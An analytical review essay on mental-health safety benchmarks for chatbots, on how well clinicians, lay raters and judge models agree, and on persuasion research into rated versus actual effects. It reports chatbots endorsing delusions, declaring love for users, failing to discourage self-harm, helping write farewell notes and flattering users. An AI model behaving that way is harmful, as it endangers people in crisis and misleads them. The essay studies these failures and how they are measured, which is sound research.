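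A month later, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, gave a gloomier account. Their test, from the company Scale AI, has no simulated user. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Each conversation has its own rubric of 6 to 20 yes-or-no criteria. An AI model drafted most of these rubrics, but clinicians reworded 88.5 per cent of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 of their own. They also gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20. A panel of three judge models decides by majority whether the chatbot's final reply meets each criterion, and then

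score = weight of the criteria met / weight of all the criteria.

An invented rubric for the woman who lost her job might have these criteria and weights: asks directly about suicide (20), acknowledges her hopelessness (15), gives a crisis line (12), does not moralise (8), helps with the CV (5). The check-in reply meets every criterion except the last and scores 55/60, or 92 per cent. The CV reply meets only the last two and scores 13/60, or 22 per cent.

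The best of 25 models scored 88.4 per cent and the median model 71.4 per cent. The median model passed 94.5 per cent of the criteria on avoiding harmful content but only 46 per cent of those on de-escalation. Rein and colleagues put most emphasis on a gap between recognising a crisis and acting on it. In 35.3 per cent of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one of the actions the clinicians wanted, such as naming a specific crisis service. This is a fairly strict test. In most of those conversations the model did offer some route to human help, and in only 5.5 per cent did it offer none.

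*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, a TIME article (Nix, 2026), covers research with a similar finding, that chatbots spot distress well but frequently don't refer users to resources. The finding is about what chatbots write, but the headline is about whether users get help, which also depends on what they do with a referral.

A checklist can also reward the wrong qualities in a reply. Rein and colleagues found that their rankings were sensitive to reply length. A long reply can cover more of the listed items, but someone in crisis may not finish reading it. They also concede that the evidence linking their score to clinicians' overall judgment of a reply is weak, so a model could gain ten points without clinicians thinking its replies any better overall.

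*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses chat histories from 18 users who had experienced delusions and said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long, that contained one or more of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring love for the user. They gave a newer model each stretch up to one of the user's messages, had it write the next reply, and used a judge model to check that reply for the behaviour. For the next message they returned to the original transcript, so the new reply did not affect what followed.

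In the original transcripts, 86.2 per cent of the replies tested for delusional behaviours showed them. When Moore and colleagues ran GPT-4o again on the same histories, the figure fell to 50.3 per cent, although GPT-4o had written most of the original replies. They expected a fall because they had deliberately selected bad stretches of conversation. The newer GPT-5.4 showed the behaviours in 15.6 per cent of replies. This is a real improvement on GPT-4o, but 50.3 per cent is a fairer baseline than 86.2 per cent.

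Longer histories made several behaviours worse. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, replies failed to discourage self-harm 30.0 per cent of the time with the ordinary history and 41.1 per cent of the time with 350 earlier messages added. A test with short conversations would probably miss this effect.

DelusionEval is closer to observed harm than the other tests here because real people reported the episodes behind it. But those people reacted to earlier replies, not the ones the judge model scored. The study also covers only 18 people, all of whom became delusional, so it can't show which of the 16 behaviours caused the harm. For example, a chatbot may also flatter thousands of heavy users who never become delusional, and the study has no data on how often that happens.

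Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, ran a much larger simulation in August 2026. AI models played 157 users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania in more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of AI models. Judge models checked for 14 behaviours. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats, which Transluce used to make the simulated users more realistic.

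Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide in these conversations. The newest ones reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The remaining harmful replies often helped with a task, such as writing a farewell note or a story about suicide when the details suggested that the story was about the user.

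OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open benchmark that covers a wider range of situations, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. OpenAI argues that earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and neglected everyday stress, difficult relationships and support for someone else. The announcement also discusses users' own perspectives, which are useful because clinicians can easily misjudge what people want from a reply. However, a user can like a reply and still do badly afterward.

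*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, is the broadest of these projects. It collects 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, each describing a behaviour and labelling it good or bad for people. For example, guiding a student's reasoning is labelled good, and simply completing the task is labelled bad. The researchers simulated 48,540 conversations with ten models, an average of six for each pairing of metric and model. Models showed the good behaviours in 68.7 per cent of evaluations but avoided the bad ones in only 53.1 per cent, and they did worst on supporting users' learning.

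The tests differ in whether the user can respond at all to the reply under test:

| Test | Source of the user's messages | Does the user respond to the tested reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Kempermann and colleagues | General questions, with a written profile for the judge model | No |
| DistressBench | Scripts by clinicians and crisis counsellors | No, the script is fixed |
| DelusionEval | Old messages from 18 real users | No, they answered an earlier reply |
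| SIM-VAIL | An AI model with instructions to provoke failures | Yes, in simulation |
| VERA-MH | An AI model playing a person at some level of suicide risk | Yes, in simulation |
| Transluce | An AI model playing one of 157 profiles | Yes, in simulation |
| ImpactBench | Simulated conversations from varied scenarios | Yes, in simulation |

In DistressBench, a reply passes on de-escalation if it contains what the clinicians believed would calm a person in the user's position. De-escalation normally means that someone calms down, but no reply can calm or alarm this user, because her next message is either already written or doesn't exist.

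### The claim of a "well understood effect"

Transluce calls seven of its 14 behaviours exploratory and describes the other seven as "clinically validated with a well understood effect on people in crisis". Transluce is therefore claiming to know what those seven behaviours do to people, while most designers claim only that clinicians approve or disapprove of a behaviour.

The announcement's main support is the standing of its advisers. More than 30 clinical experts, from organisations including the American Psychological Association, Harvard Medical School and Crisis Text Line, helped to define and validate the behaviours. Transluce also describes checking its simulated users and judge models with human labels, automated diagnostics and the anonymised data on real chats. These checks can show that a simulated user writes like a real one, or that a judge model recognises a farewell note,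 but they don't measure what happens to a person who gets help with such a note.

The experts may well have had research in mind. For some conduct, such as urging a suicidal person to go through with it, hardly anyone would ask for a trial to show harm. But the effect of pointing a user towards human support depends on whether she makes contact and what happens then. Even good evidence about what a counsellor should say might not carry over to a chatbot, for the same reason that evidence on statins did not carry over to torcetrapib.

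A review published eleven days before Transluce's announcement reached far more tentative conclusions. SmarterArticles reports that Alexander Diel, John Torous, Pim Cuijpers and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots and catalogued 22 types of harm. They called the conceptual work on these harms speculative. They also found that it remains unclear how often hallucination, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) occur and how they affect users. The review doesn't refute Transluce, whose categories are different, but it is relevant because a chatbot that goes along with a delusion is doing something very like sycophancy.

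The most charitable reading of "well understood effect" is that clinicians broadly agree on which of these seven behaviours are good practice and which are bad. That would be worth knowing, and Transluce's results would be nearly as useful if the sentence claimed only that. Supporting the stronger claim would take studies of people in crisis, but the announcement cites expert endorsement instead.

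### The defence that a score measures conduct

Designers of these tests say they audit a chatbot's conduct against clinical standards and don't predict what will happen to any individual, which is a good reply to the complaint that they never observe a user. VERA-MH's designers describe it as a test of safety, not efficacy, with a rubric that reflects current best practice. Rein and colleagues say they score what a model does in response to distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is similarly careful when it reports that an update cut responses that "fall short of our desired behavior" by 65 to 80 per cent.

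This defence works if taken literally, because it then claims only that a reply breached a standard, which can be shown from the reply and the standard alone. Professions discipline people for bad practice without waiting for a death, and a developer should likewise act on bad replies without waiting for one. If an older model encouraged suicide and a newer one does not, that is an improvement, whether or not anyone can measure the lives saved. Simulation also lets researchers test every model on the same crisis without exposing a real person to it.

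But it covers only some of what the tests measure. It doesn't fit the work of Kempermann and colleagues, who define safety as how safe advice is for an individual "when acted upon". The chatbots in their first study also knew nothing about the user. A doctor doesn't breach a standard by overlooking something she couldn't have known, although she may breach one by failing to ask. So unless the chatbots are being faulted for not asking, the fall from 5 to 3 predicts harm but doesn't establish misconduct.

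SIM-VAIL's main scale starts by measuring conduct, with 1 for no concerning behaviour, but its top score of 10 is for "clearly harmful behavior". Weilnhammer and colleagues go further in their interpretation, reporting that risk was highest when supportive replies "reinforced the psychological mechanisms underlying the simulated user's vulnerability". They call this pattern a Vulnerability Amplifying Interaction Loop, the VAIL in the system's name. They found that a chatbot grows more agreeable as a model playing a manic user grows more insistent. The psychological mechanism is an assumption taken from theories of mental illness and written into the simulated user's profile. It may be correct, but the behaviour of a model instructed to escalate isn't evidence that a manic person would escalate.

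ImpactBench has the widest gap between what it measures and what it is meant to show. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that the scores summarise how consistently models showed certain behaviours in simulated conversations. Yet the title calls it a benchmark of "AI impact on humans", and they want it to help developers anticipate effects on people "before those effects occur". To support this step, they ask contributors to justify each metric with published research. Each metric is therefore a surrogate for effects on people, and its value depends on whether the research behind it applies to this behaviour, these users and this kind of chatbot. Combining 809 metrics does not correct for any that are wrong.

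Even an audit that scores only a chatbot's conduct needs a settled standard. Rein and colleagues found that their clinicians disagreed most about whether a reply recognises a crisis, apparently because nobody had decided whether the reply has to name the distress or can show recognition implicitly. Either standard would be defensible, and the same reply could pass one and fail the other.

The defence is weaker for rankings of models by total score than for single criteria, because totals depend on how the criteria are weighted. A professional standard may say that a clinician should ask about suicide and should also answer the patient's question, but it does not usually say that the first is worth 20 points and the second 5. Whoever sets those weights has to judge which omission matters more, and for a user in crisis that is largely a judgment about consequences. Under the invented rubric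 above, a reply that gave the woman her CV template and a crisis line but didn't ask about suicide would score 25/60, or 42 per cent. It might still be the best of the three replies if she would have closed the window on any chatbot that asked.

*Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (2026) describes the disagreement as one between technical evaluators, who often settle for benchmark wins, and clinicians and users, who look for changes in symptoms, functioning and safety over time. Mixed replies illustrate the difference. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce found that helpful and harmful behaviours increasingly occur in the same response. A model may urge the user to seek support and, a few lines later, supply the suicide story that the user asked for. An audit can record the good behaviour and the bad one, but it can't show whether that user is better off than one who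 was refused and went elsewhere for the story.

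## Agreement studies of clinicians, lay raters and judge models

Designers who can't observe users usually defend their scores by showing that raters agree. Clinicians agree well in some of these studies and hardly at all in others. Agreement seems to depend more on what the researchers asked them to rate than on who they were.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues give the fullest account of disagreement among clinicians. They wrote 90 messages about conditions such as depression, psychosis and ADHD, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. Each then independently rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model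 had written it.

A single psychiatrist's ratings fell in the "poor" range, below 0.40, on every factor:

| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
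| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

The psychiatrists' agreement was second and third lowest on likelihood and severity, the two factors closest to a harm score. They agreed more on whether a reply was attentive to the user than on whether it was dangerous.

Agreement was worst on boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply states the limits of an AI and points to professional help. Jafari and colleagues also computed Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was −0.203 for boundaries and slightly negative for three other factors, but the confidence intervals for those three include zero, so only agreement on boundaries was clearly worse than chance.

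Alpha for boundaries is negative because two raters kept to different parts of the scale. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, while Rater A used 3, 4 and 5. Of the 170 replies that A gave a 4, C gave 163 a 2. Their scores for the same reply therefore differed more than two ratings drawn at random would, which pushes alpha below zero. This doesn't mean that A and C ranked the replies in opposite orders, because C gave nearly all of them the same score.

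In an interview afterwards, C said that only replies that reminded the user they came from an AI, not a professional, earned a high mark. A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues treat this as a conflict of values that discussion could not settle, which seems too strong. Their printed rubric requires a "clear role statement" for a 4, which is closer to C's rule, so A may have read the rubric loosely. A yes-or-no question about whether the reply identifies itself as an AI would probably have removed most of the disagreement, though the two psychiatrists could still differ about whether a reply should do so.

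Jafari and colleagues put most weight on their finding that disagreement was widest for suicide and self-harm. On a five-point scale, the ratings of a reply typically lay 0.598 points from their average for suicidal ideation and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. But the distance was slightly higher for hallucinations, at 0.602, and the gap between suicidal ideation and ADHD is only about a seventh of a point. The individual replies are stronger evidence, because the six that divided the psychiatrists most were all about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

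The interviews suggested that each psychiatrist had a different idea of a good reply. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and gave the highest ratings overall. B cared most about whether the user would then seek help, and worried about a safe reply "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". The check-in reply could have this effect on the woman who wanted a CV. C considered users' cultures and what help they could reach, and gave the lowest ratings overall.

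These accounts fit the numbers less well than Jafari and colleagues suggest. They describe C as consistently strict, seeing the most harm and the least quality. But if the harm scales ran in the direction given in the printed rubric, C was the strictest of the three on quality and the most lenient on harm. The study also had only one psychiatrist per philosophy, so it can't separate the effect of a school of thought from one person's habits.

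### Explaining the higher agreement in VERA-MH

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, the validation study for VERA-MH, measured agreement among six psychologists, counsellors and therapists, all employees of Spring Health, the company behind the test. Three of them rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts and whether it guided the user to human care. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, and all three clinicians agreed on 336 of the 450 ratings.

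Comparing an ICC of 0.27 with an alpha of 0.77 understates the gap between the two studies. Jafari and colleagues' overall alpha was 0.147, so the choice of statistic doesn't explain the gap.

The spread of cases explains more, because an ICC is a share of the total variation and falls when the replies are all much alike. Suppose that raters' errors have a variance of 0.5. If the replies' true scores have a variance of 1, the ICC is 1/1.5, or 0.67. If that variance is only 0.1, the same raters get an ICC of 0.1/0.6, or 0.17. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists gave average severity ratings between 3.9 and 4.7 out of 5, which suggests that many replies were bunched near the top. VERA-MH's clinicians had a broader mix, with 31 per cent of ratings given as "Best Practice", 34 per cent as "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm", 24 per cent as "High Potential for Harm" and the rest as not relevant.

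But raters can disagree even when the replies they rate vary widely in safety. To validate SIM-VAIL, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* used 375 exchanges, each with one simulated message and one reply, chosen to cover all ten levels of the judge model's scale. Twenty-seven doctors recruited through Prolific gave 488 ratings of how safe or unsafe the replies were, from 1 to 10. On the 104 exchanges that at least two doctors rated, their ratings correlated at 0.41 and the single-rater ICC was 0.31, about as low as in the psychiatrists' study.

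The low agreement is hard to blame on a lack of expertise, because three psychiatrists did no better than these doctors, who may have known little psychiatry. Of the 27 doctors, 17 did not disclose a specialty, six were family doctors, three were non-specialists and one was an anaesthetist.

VERA-MH's clinicians have the same employer and share procedures and attitudes to risk, which its designers acknowledge may have inflated the agreement figure. The clinicians also received training beforehand and feedback after every 30 conversations, which probably raised agreement. But people can reach similar agreement without sharing a clinical workplace. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.80 between two people with no clinical training who assessed 64 replies to users with psychosis.

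Those two raters answered seven yes-or-no questions about each reply. The researchers had developed the questions with psychologists and psychiatrists, and had reworded the ones on which practice ratings disagreed. VERA-MH's clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, and fixed rules turned the items into a rating. Nobody in either study had to estimate how much harm a reply would do. The psychiatrists and the 27 doctors did, which is probably the main reason they agreed less.

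In the psychosis study, too, agreement was higher on the more specific questions. When a panel of judge models answered the seven questions, its kappa with the human raters was 0.97 on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether a reply encouraged or embellished a delusion. A referral is easy to check for. Embellishment is easy to spot in the worst cases, as when Llama advised a user who saw green shadows to build a protective barrier against them, but milder cases need interpretation. Specific questions help only if raters apply the same rule, though. In the psychiatrists' study, boundaries was one of the more concrete factors, yet it had the worst agreement.

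Rules about specific behaviours can also lead raters to very different scores. VERA-MH rates each dimension by the worst behaviour, so one disputed item can move a conversation from the top category to the bottom. The most common split between two clinicians was "Best Practice" against "High Potential for Harm", which accounted for 27.5 per cent of 229 disagreements.

Under VERA-MH's rules, the CV reply would fail on confirming risk if the woman's remark counts as a sign of danger, because it never asks about suicide. Trained clinicians would probably agree that the question is missing, but the label "High Potential for Harm" would come from the rubric.

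### What lay raters notice

Many developers ask ordinary people which replies they prefer. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested what such raters miss in emotional support. GPT-5.6 answered each of about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or wanted advice, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The researchers scored the replies for soothing (comforting the user), reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the user's account of what happened or who is to blame).

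Two judge models scored all the replies. The friend and therapist replies both soothed more than the uninstructed replies. The friend replies also endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist replies did the opposite.

The researchers then showed 90 of the replies to 94 American adults, who looked for the same behaviours. Agreement between individual lay raters was poor for soothing (ICC 0.29) and reframing (0.27), and almost absent for endorsing (0.08). Two clinically trained raters had both marked 30 instances of endorsing in the replies they coded, and a majority of the lay raters spotted 18 of these (60 per cent). The lay raters also found the friend and the therapist almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4.

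A developer who relies on helpfulness ratings could make a chatbot much more inclined to take the user's side without seeing any change in those ratings. This warning is useful, but it depends on an expert standard that is itself not very reliable. The two trained raters had a kappa of 0.80 for soothing but only 0.40 for endorsing, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. For endorsing, agreement between the average lay score and the average expert score was 0.41, about the same as between the two experts.

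The title also claims more than the study tested, because the lay raters read strangers' posts. The person who wrote a post knows what happened and might more easily see that a reply has gone too far, or might find it harder because they already believe their own account. Chi and colleagues didn't measure how replies affected anyone, and they acknowledge that endorsement can be appropriate, for example when someone really was treated unfairly.

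Mental health professionals' ratings of quality can also differ from their judgments of safety. *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had 100 of these professionals assess answers to real questions from a counselling forum, with five assessing each answer. Llama 3.3 had the highest average rating for overall quality, 4.29 out of 5, but it was also the model most often flagged for giving medical advice that only a licensed clinician should give. The professionals flagged 14 per cent of its answers for this, against 7 per cent for GPT-4. A test that asked them only for an overall rating would have ranked the model most often flagged for such advice first.

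### Why a judge model can match clinicians so well

In several of these studies, a judge model matched the human raters better than they matched each other:

| Study | Human raters with each other | Judge model with human raters |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* | alpha 0.77 | alpha 0.81, with the clinicians' majority view |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | r = 0.41 | r = 0.49, with one doctor |
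| Chi and colleagues, endorsing | kappa 0.40 | kappa 0.63 and 0.65, with the experts' average |
| Reese and colleagues | kappa 0.80 | kappa 0.56 to 0.75, with the raters' agreed answers |

Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude from their figures that the automated ratings are at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgment. This is less impressive than it sounds, because random errors by both doctors lower the correlation between their ratings, while mainly the doctor's errors lower the correlation between a doctor and a judge model that makes few random errors. The doctors correlate with each other at 0.41, so a model that perfectly reproduced their shared opinion would correlate with one doctor at √0.41, or 0.64.

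The same reasoning gives an estimate of how well SIM-VAIL's judge model tracks the shared opinion:

correlation with shared opinion = 0.49 / √0.41 ≈ 0.77.

The judge model is a better guide to what doctors in general think than any single doctor, whose ratings correlate with that overall opinion at 0.64. This makes the model useful for anyone who wants an inexpensive estimate of medical opinion.

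It says very little about users. Suppose the doctors' shared opinion correlates at 0.5 with the replies' true effects. The judge model's correlation with those effects must then lie in the range

0.77 × 0.5 ± √((1 − 0.77²) × (1 − 0.5²)),

which runs from −0.17 to 0.94. The model could be much better than the doctors at predicting effects, or slightly worse than useless, and it would match the doctors equally well in both cases.

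A judge model's agreement score rises further when the model is compared with raters' average or majority rating. Chi and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that their judge models outperformed the experts.

SIM-VAIL reports a higher figure, an ICC of 0.73 between its judge model and a psychiatrist who scored 270 whole conversations. The psychiatrist was Weilnhammer, the paper's first author, who had also helped to write the simulated users' profiles and choose the dimensions of risk. The 0.73 is therefore mainly evidence that the judge model follows its designer's idea of concerning behaviour. Whole conversations may also be easier to score consistently than the single exchanges that the 27 doctors saw.

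### Agreement from a shared rubric or shared training

VERA-MH's judge model received the same items and instructions as the clinicians, and the judge models in the psychosis study answered the same seven questions as the human raters. High agreement under these conditions shows that the questions are clear. It doesn't show that the answers measure harm, since two people would also agree perfectly on the number of words in a reply, which may have nothing to do with harm.

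One of the seven questions shows that a criterion can be clear without being correct. Reese and colleagues mark a reply down if it challenges or questions a delusion, because they think this is unlikely to help and may lead the user to look for more justification. Yet they also cite guidelines that tell clinicians to offer patients with psychosis other explanations and encourage them to re-evaluate their beliefs. A researcher who followed those guidelines could write a rubric that rewards gentle questioning. Raters and judge models would probably agree about equally well under either rubric, even though the two rubrics would give some replies opposite marks.

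Judge models can also agree because they share scoring habits. In the study of lay raters, the two judge models, Qwen and Claude, agreed with each other at 0.75 to 0.78 but with the experts at only 0.63 to 0.72. SIM-VAIL's whole-conversation scores from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 correlated at 0.91. These models come from different companies but were trained on much of the same kind of text, so they may share assumptions about what a caring reply looks like.

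Two studies provide some direct evidence that judge models share errors. Li and colleagues found that judge models systematically overrated chatbots' answers and overlooked safety concerns that the professionals had identified. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026), four judge models and three experts with psychiatric training scored replies in 1,000 conversations. All four models rated empathy higher than the experts did, by 0.58 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale, so comparing the models only with each other would not reveal the inflation.

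Badawi and colleagues found that judge models' scores tracked the experts' very closely on how much guidance a reply gave, with ICCs from 0.85 to 0.95, but less closely on safety, with ICCs from 0.26 to 0.69. The researchers averaged each chatbot's scores over all the conversations before comparing them, so these figures measure agreement about chatbots rather than individual replies. A judge model could rank the nine chatbots correctly and still miss a reply that tells someone to stop taking lithium. The low safety ICCs are also hard to interpret because the experts' average safety scores for the nine chatbots all lay between 4.46 and 4.96 out of 5, so the chatbots differed too little to rank easily.

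Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report that ImpactBench's judge model agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3 per cent of reviewed cases, a kappa of 0.667. This kappa also depends on the mix of cases. The two figures imply chance agreement of 50 per cent, so the cases probably split about evenly between the two labels. In ordinary use, bad replies may be much rarer. If 5 per cent of replies were bad and the judge model got one in six wrong among both good and bad replies, it would still agree with the experts 83 per cent of the time, but kappa would fall to about 0.28, and about four in five of the replies it flagged would be fine.

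Missed cases are more worrying than false alarms. Depending on the model, VERA-MH's judge models gave the worst rating in 77 to 85 per cent of the cases where the clinicians' consensus did. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians much more on conversations with an older chatbot, GPT-4o itself (alpha 0.92), than on those with Gemini 3 (0.71). Each figure comes from only 30 conversations. But if newer chatbots give longer and more mixed replies, a judge model validated on older ones may do worse on them.

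### Averaging experts or keeping their views apart

The usual response to disagreement is to average it. In the psychiatrists' study, averaging three ratings raised the overall ICC from 0.269 to 0.525, and more raters would raise it further. The number needed to reach 0.75, the usual threshold for "excellent", is

n = 3 × (1 − ICC) / ICC,

where ICC is the value for one rater. For severity of harm this comes to 14 psychiatrists, and for boundaries to 32. That is expensive but not absurd, given that Li and colleagues recruited 100 professionals.

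On this view, much of the disagreement also has little effect on how the chatbots rank. Rater A's overall average was about half a point higher than C's, but every psychiatrist rated every reply, so A's leniency raised all four chatbots' averages by roughly the same amount.

Jafari and colleagues think averaging destroys information. Suppose psychiatrist A gives a reply 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gives it 2. The average is 3, which in their rubric means a partial disclaimer in a reply that is still slightly too directive. Neither psychiatrist thinks this describes the reply. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging is a policy choice, because it settles which mistakes a system will make and which users will bear the risk. Strict boundaries may put off people who have nowhere else to turn, while loose ones may encourage people to treat a chatbot as a therapist. They recommend keeping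 the full set of ratings, analysing different clinical outlooks separately, and disclosing whose judgments went into a system.

Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so the evidence doesn't show how much of their disagreement is principled and how much is noise. If A had rated the replies again a month later, and the new ratings had matched A's first ratings much better than C's, the case for distinct clinical outlooks would be strong. If the new ratings had differed from A's first ratings nearly as much as from C's, most of the disagreement would be noise, and averaging would be the right response.

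Whether to average the psychiatrists' ratings also depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it measures whether a reply meets a professional standard, and the profession hasn't settled that standard, an average hides the dispute. Researchers would do better to report that one psychiatrist requires a disclaimer and another doesn't. If the score is a forecast of harm, the psychiatrists are disagreeing about a question that has an answer, at least for groups of users, and averaging their forecasts is sensible when their errors are independent.

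The separate ratings are still worth keeping. A reply that two psychiatrists consider harmless and a third considers dangerous might have the same average as one that all three consider mildly risky, but it might suit most users and badly hurt a few, particularly if the three were picturing different people. Although Psychiatrist B told the interviewers, "There's no blood test for a good response," researchers can follow up the people who received a reply and, if they have kept each psychiatrist's ratings, find out whose forecasts were closest.

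## Studies that compare judgments of a text with its effect on readers

Few studies have followed up the recipients of chatbot replies in this way, but persuasion researchers have compared forecasts with results for decades. Before a health agency pays to broadcast an anti-smoking advert, it often shows several candidates to a test audience and asks how convincing each one is. Researchers call these ratings perceived effectiveness. Actual effectiveness is the change an advert causes in people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour, which an experiment can measure. Perceived effectiveness resembles a harm score because in both cases someone reads a text and estimates its effect on readers.

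### Ratings of adverts and their measured effects

Early evidence seemed to support these ratings. In *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude, after adjusting for measurement error. They concluded that the ratings were valuable for developing campaigns.

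In 2018 Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher at Northwestern University, looked at how often the higher-rated of two messages persuaded more people. It did so in 58 per cent of 151 comparisons, which was not significantly better than guessing. Across 35 studies, the average rank correlation between messages' ratings and their effects was −0.05.

Both findings can be true, because the 0.41 describes people and the −0.05 describes messages. O'Keefe (2024), in *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses*, shows how they can diverge. He invents scores for twelve people, each of whom reads one of three stories:

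| Story | Average absorption in the story | Average persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 63 |
| B | 67 | 67 |
| C | 63 | 71 |

Across the twelve readers, absorption and persuasion correlate at 0.90, yet the most absorbing story is the least persuasive. Scores vary much more between readers of the same story (from 40 to 94 in story B) than between stories, so the correlation mostly reflects differences between readers. Someone choosing a story or a chatbot reply needs the correlation across texts. O'Keefe found that researchers had relied on the correlation across readers instead in work on guilt appeals, website design and brain recordings.

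Ratings of perceived effectiveness may depend more on the rater than on the advert. A smoker who has already set a date to quit might find the adverts convincing and later quit, while a committed smoker might find them stupid and keep smoking. Their ratings would then predict quitting even if the adverts had no effect on anyone. Several studies fit this account. For example, non-smokers tend to rate anti-smoking adverts more highly than smokers do. Chatbot data could mislead a developer in the same way if users approve of a reply partly because they are already recovering.

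Even a correlation of 0.41 across messages would not make it easy to choose between them. If ratings and effects are normally distributed, the chance that the higher-rated of two messages is also the more effective is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π,

which comes to 63 per cent when r is 0.41.

### The case for perceived effectiveness

O'Keefe's review drew three replies the same year. Cappella argued that perceived effectiveness is a reliable and valid measure of persuasiveness, and Davis and Duke pointed to the success of real public-health campaigns. Noar, Barker and Yzer wrote the third reply. Noar and colleagues later pooled six studies that followed people over time and found that those who rated anti-smoking messages more highly were more likely to intend to quit (a correlation of 0.26) and to change their smoking (0.20). These are again correlations across people, so they don't answer O'Keefe's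 objection.

A better argument for defenders is that researchers ask different kinds of question. Some are about the advert itself ("this ad grabs my attention"), and others are about its effect on the person answering ("this ad discourages me from vaping"). In 2021 researchers compared the two kinds in a randomised trial with 1,514 American teenagers who were open to vaping. Once a week for three weeks, some watched vaping-prevention adverts and others watched plain videos on subjects such as how vapes are made. The teenagers rated the adverts above the plain videos by 0.89 standard deviations on questions about effects and by 0.34 on questions about the advert itself. A week after the last viewing, those who had seen the adverts were 0.17 standard deviations less open to vaping than the other group.

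The ratings therefore correctly identified the more effective option, although the gap in ratings about effects was five times the gap in outcomes. But an agency usually has to choose between two professional adverts, rather than between a professional advert and black text on a white screen. The trial included that comparison too. The teenagers rated adverts about damage to health 0.21 standard deviations higher on effects than adverts about addiction, but their openness to vaping afterwards differed by only 0.05, which could easily be chance.

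Small experiments may also make raters look worse than they are. Suppose that the better of two messages has an advantage of 0.05 standard deviations, and that 200 people read each one. The worse message will then come out ahead in 31 per cent of experiments. Raters who identified the truly better message 70 per cent of the time would appear to be right with a frequency of only

0.70 × 0.69 + 0.30 × 0.31 ≈ 0.58.

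This matches the figure in O'Keefe's review, so the review's result is consistent with raters having moderate skill. Advantages this small are plausible, since *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 design choices, such as whether to tell a story or stress losses over gains, and found small average differences.

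Attitudes and intentions have a much better record than ratings as stand-ins for behaviour. O'Keefe's *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) compared effects within 317 studies and found that messages' relative effectiveness was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. This is probably because attitudes and intentions are measured in people who have received one of the messages, so nobody has to forecast the messages' effects. This suggests that a short questionnaire for chatbot users might be more informative than a careful score from an outsider. However, distress may not track self-harm as closely as attitudes track behaviour.

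### Rating a text on someone else's behalf

Unlike most people who pretest adverts, harm raters are usually outside the audience for the text they judge. *Interpreting Perceived Effectiveness* suggests that this can bias ratings. Its 195 participants rated messages that encouraged screening for bowel cancer, and those under 50, who were outside the target audience, gave ratings that were biased downwards. Ratings also rose as the question referred to a more abstract person. "A vulnerable user" is fairly abstract, so a rater might score a reply differently if the question were about a particular patient. A study of screening messages can't show whether such a bias would raise or lower harm ratings.

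McLeod, Detenber and Eveland, in *Behind the third-person effect*, found that people's estimates of media effects on others followed a naive "magic bullet" model, in which more exposure means more effect. When people judged effects on themselves, they used a more complex model in which the effect depended on circumstances. A harm rater who used the magic-bullet model would assume that a bad sentence hurts whoever reads it.

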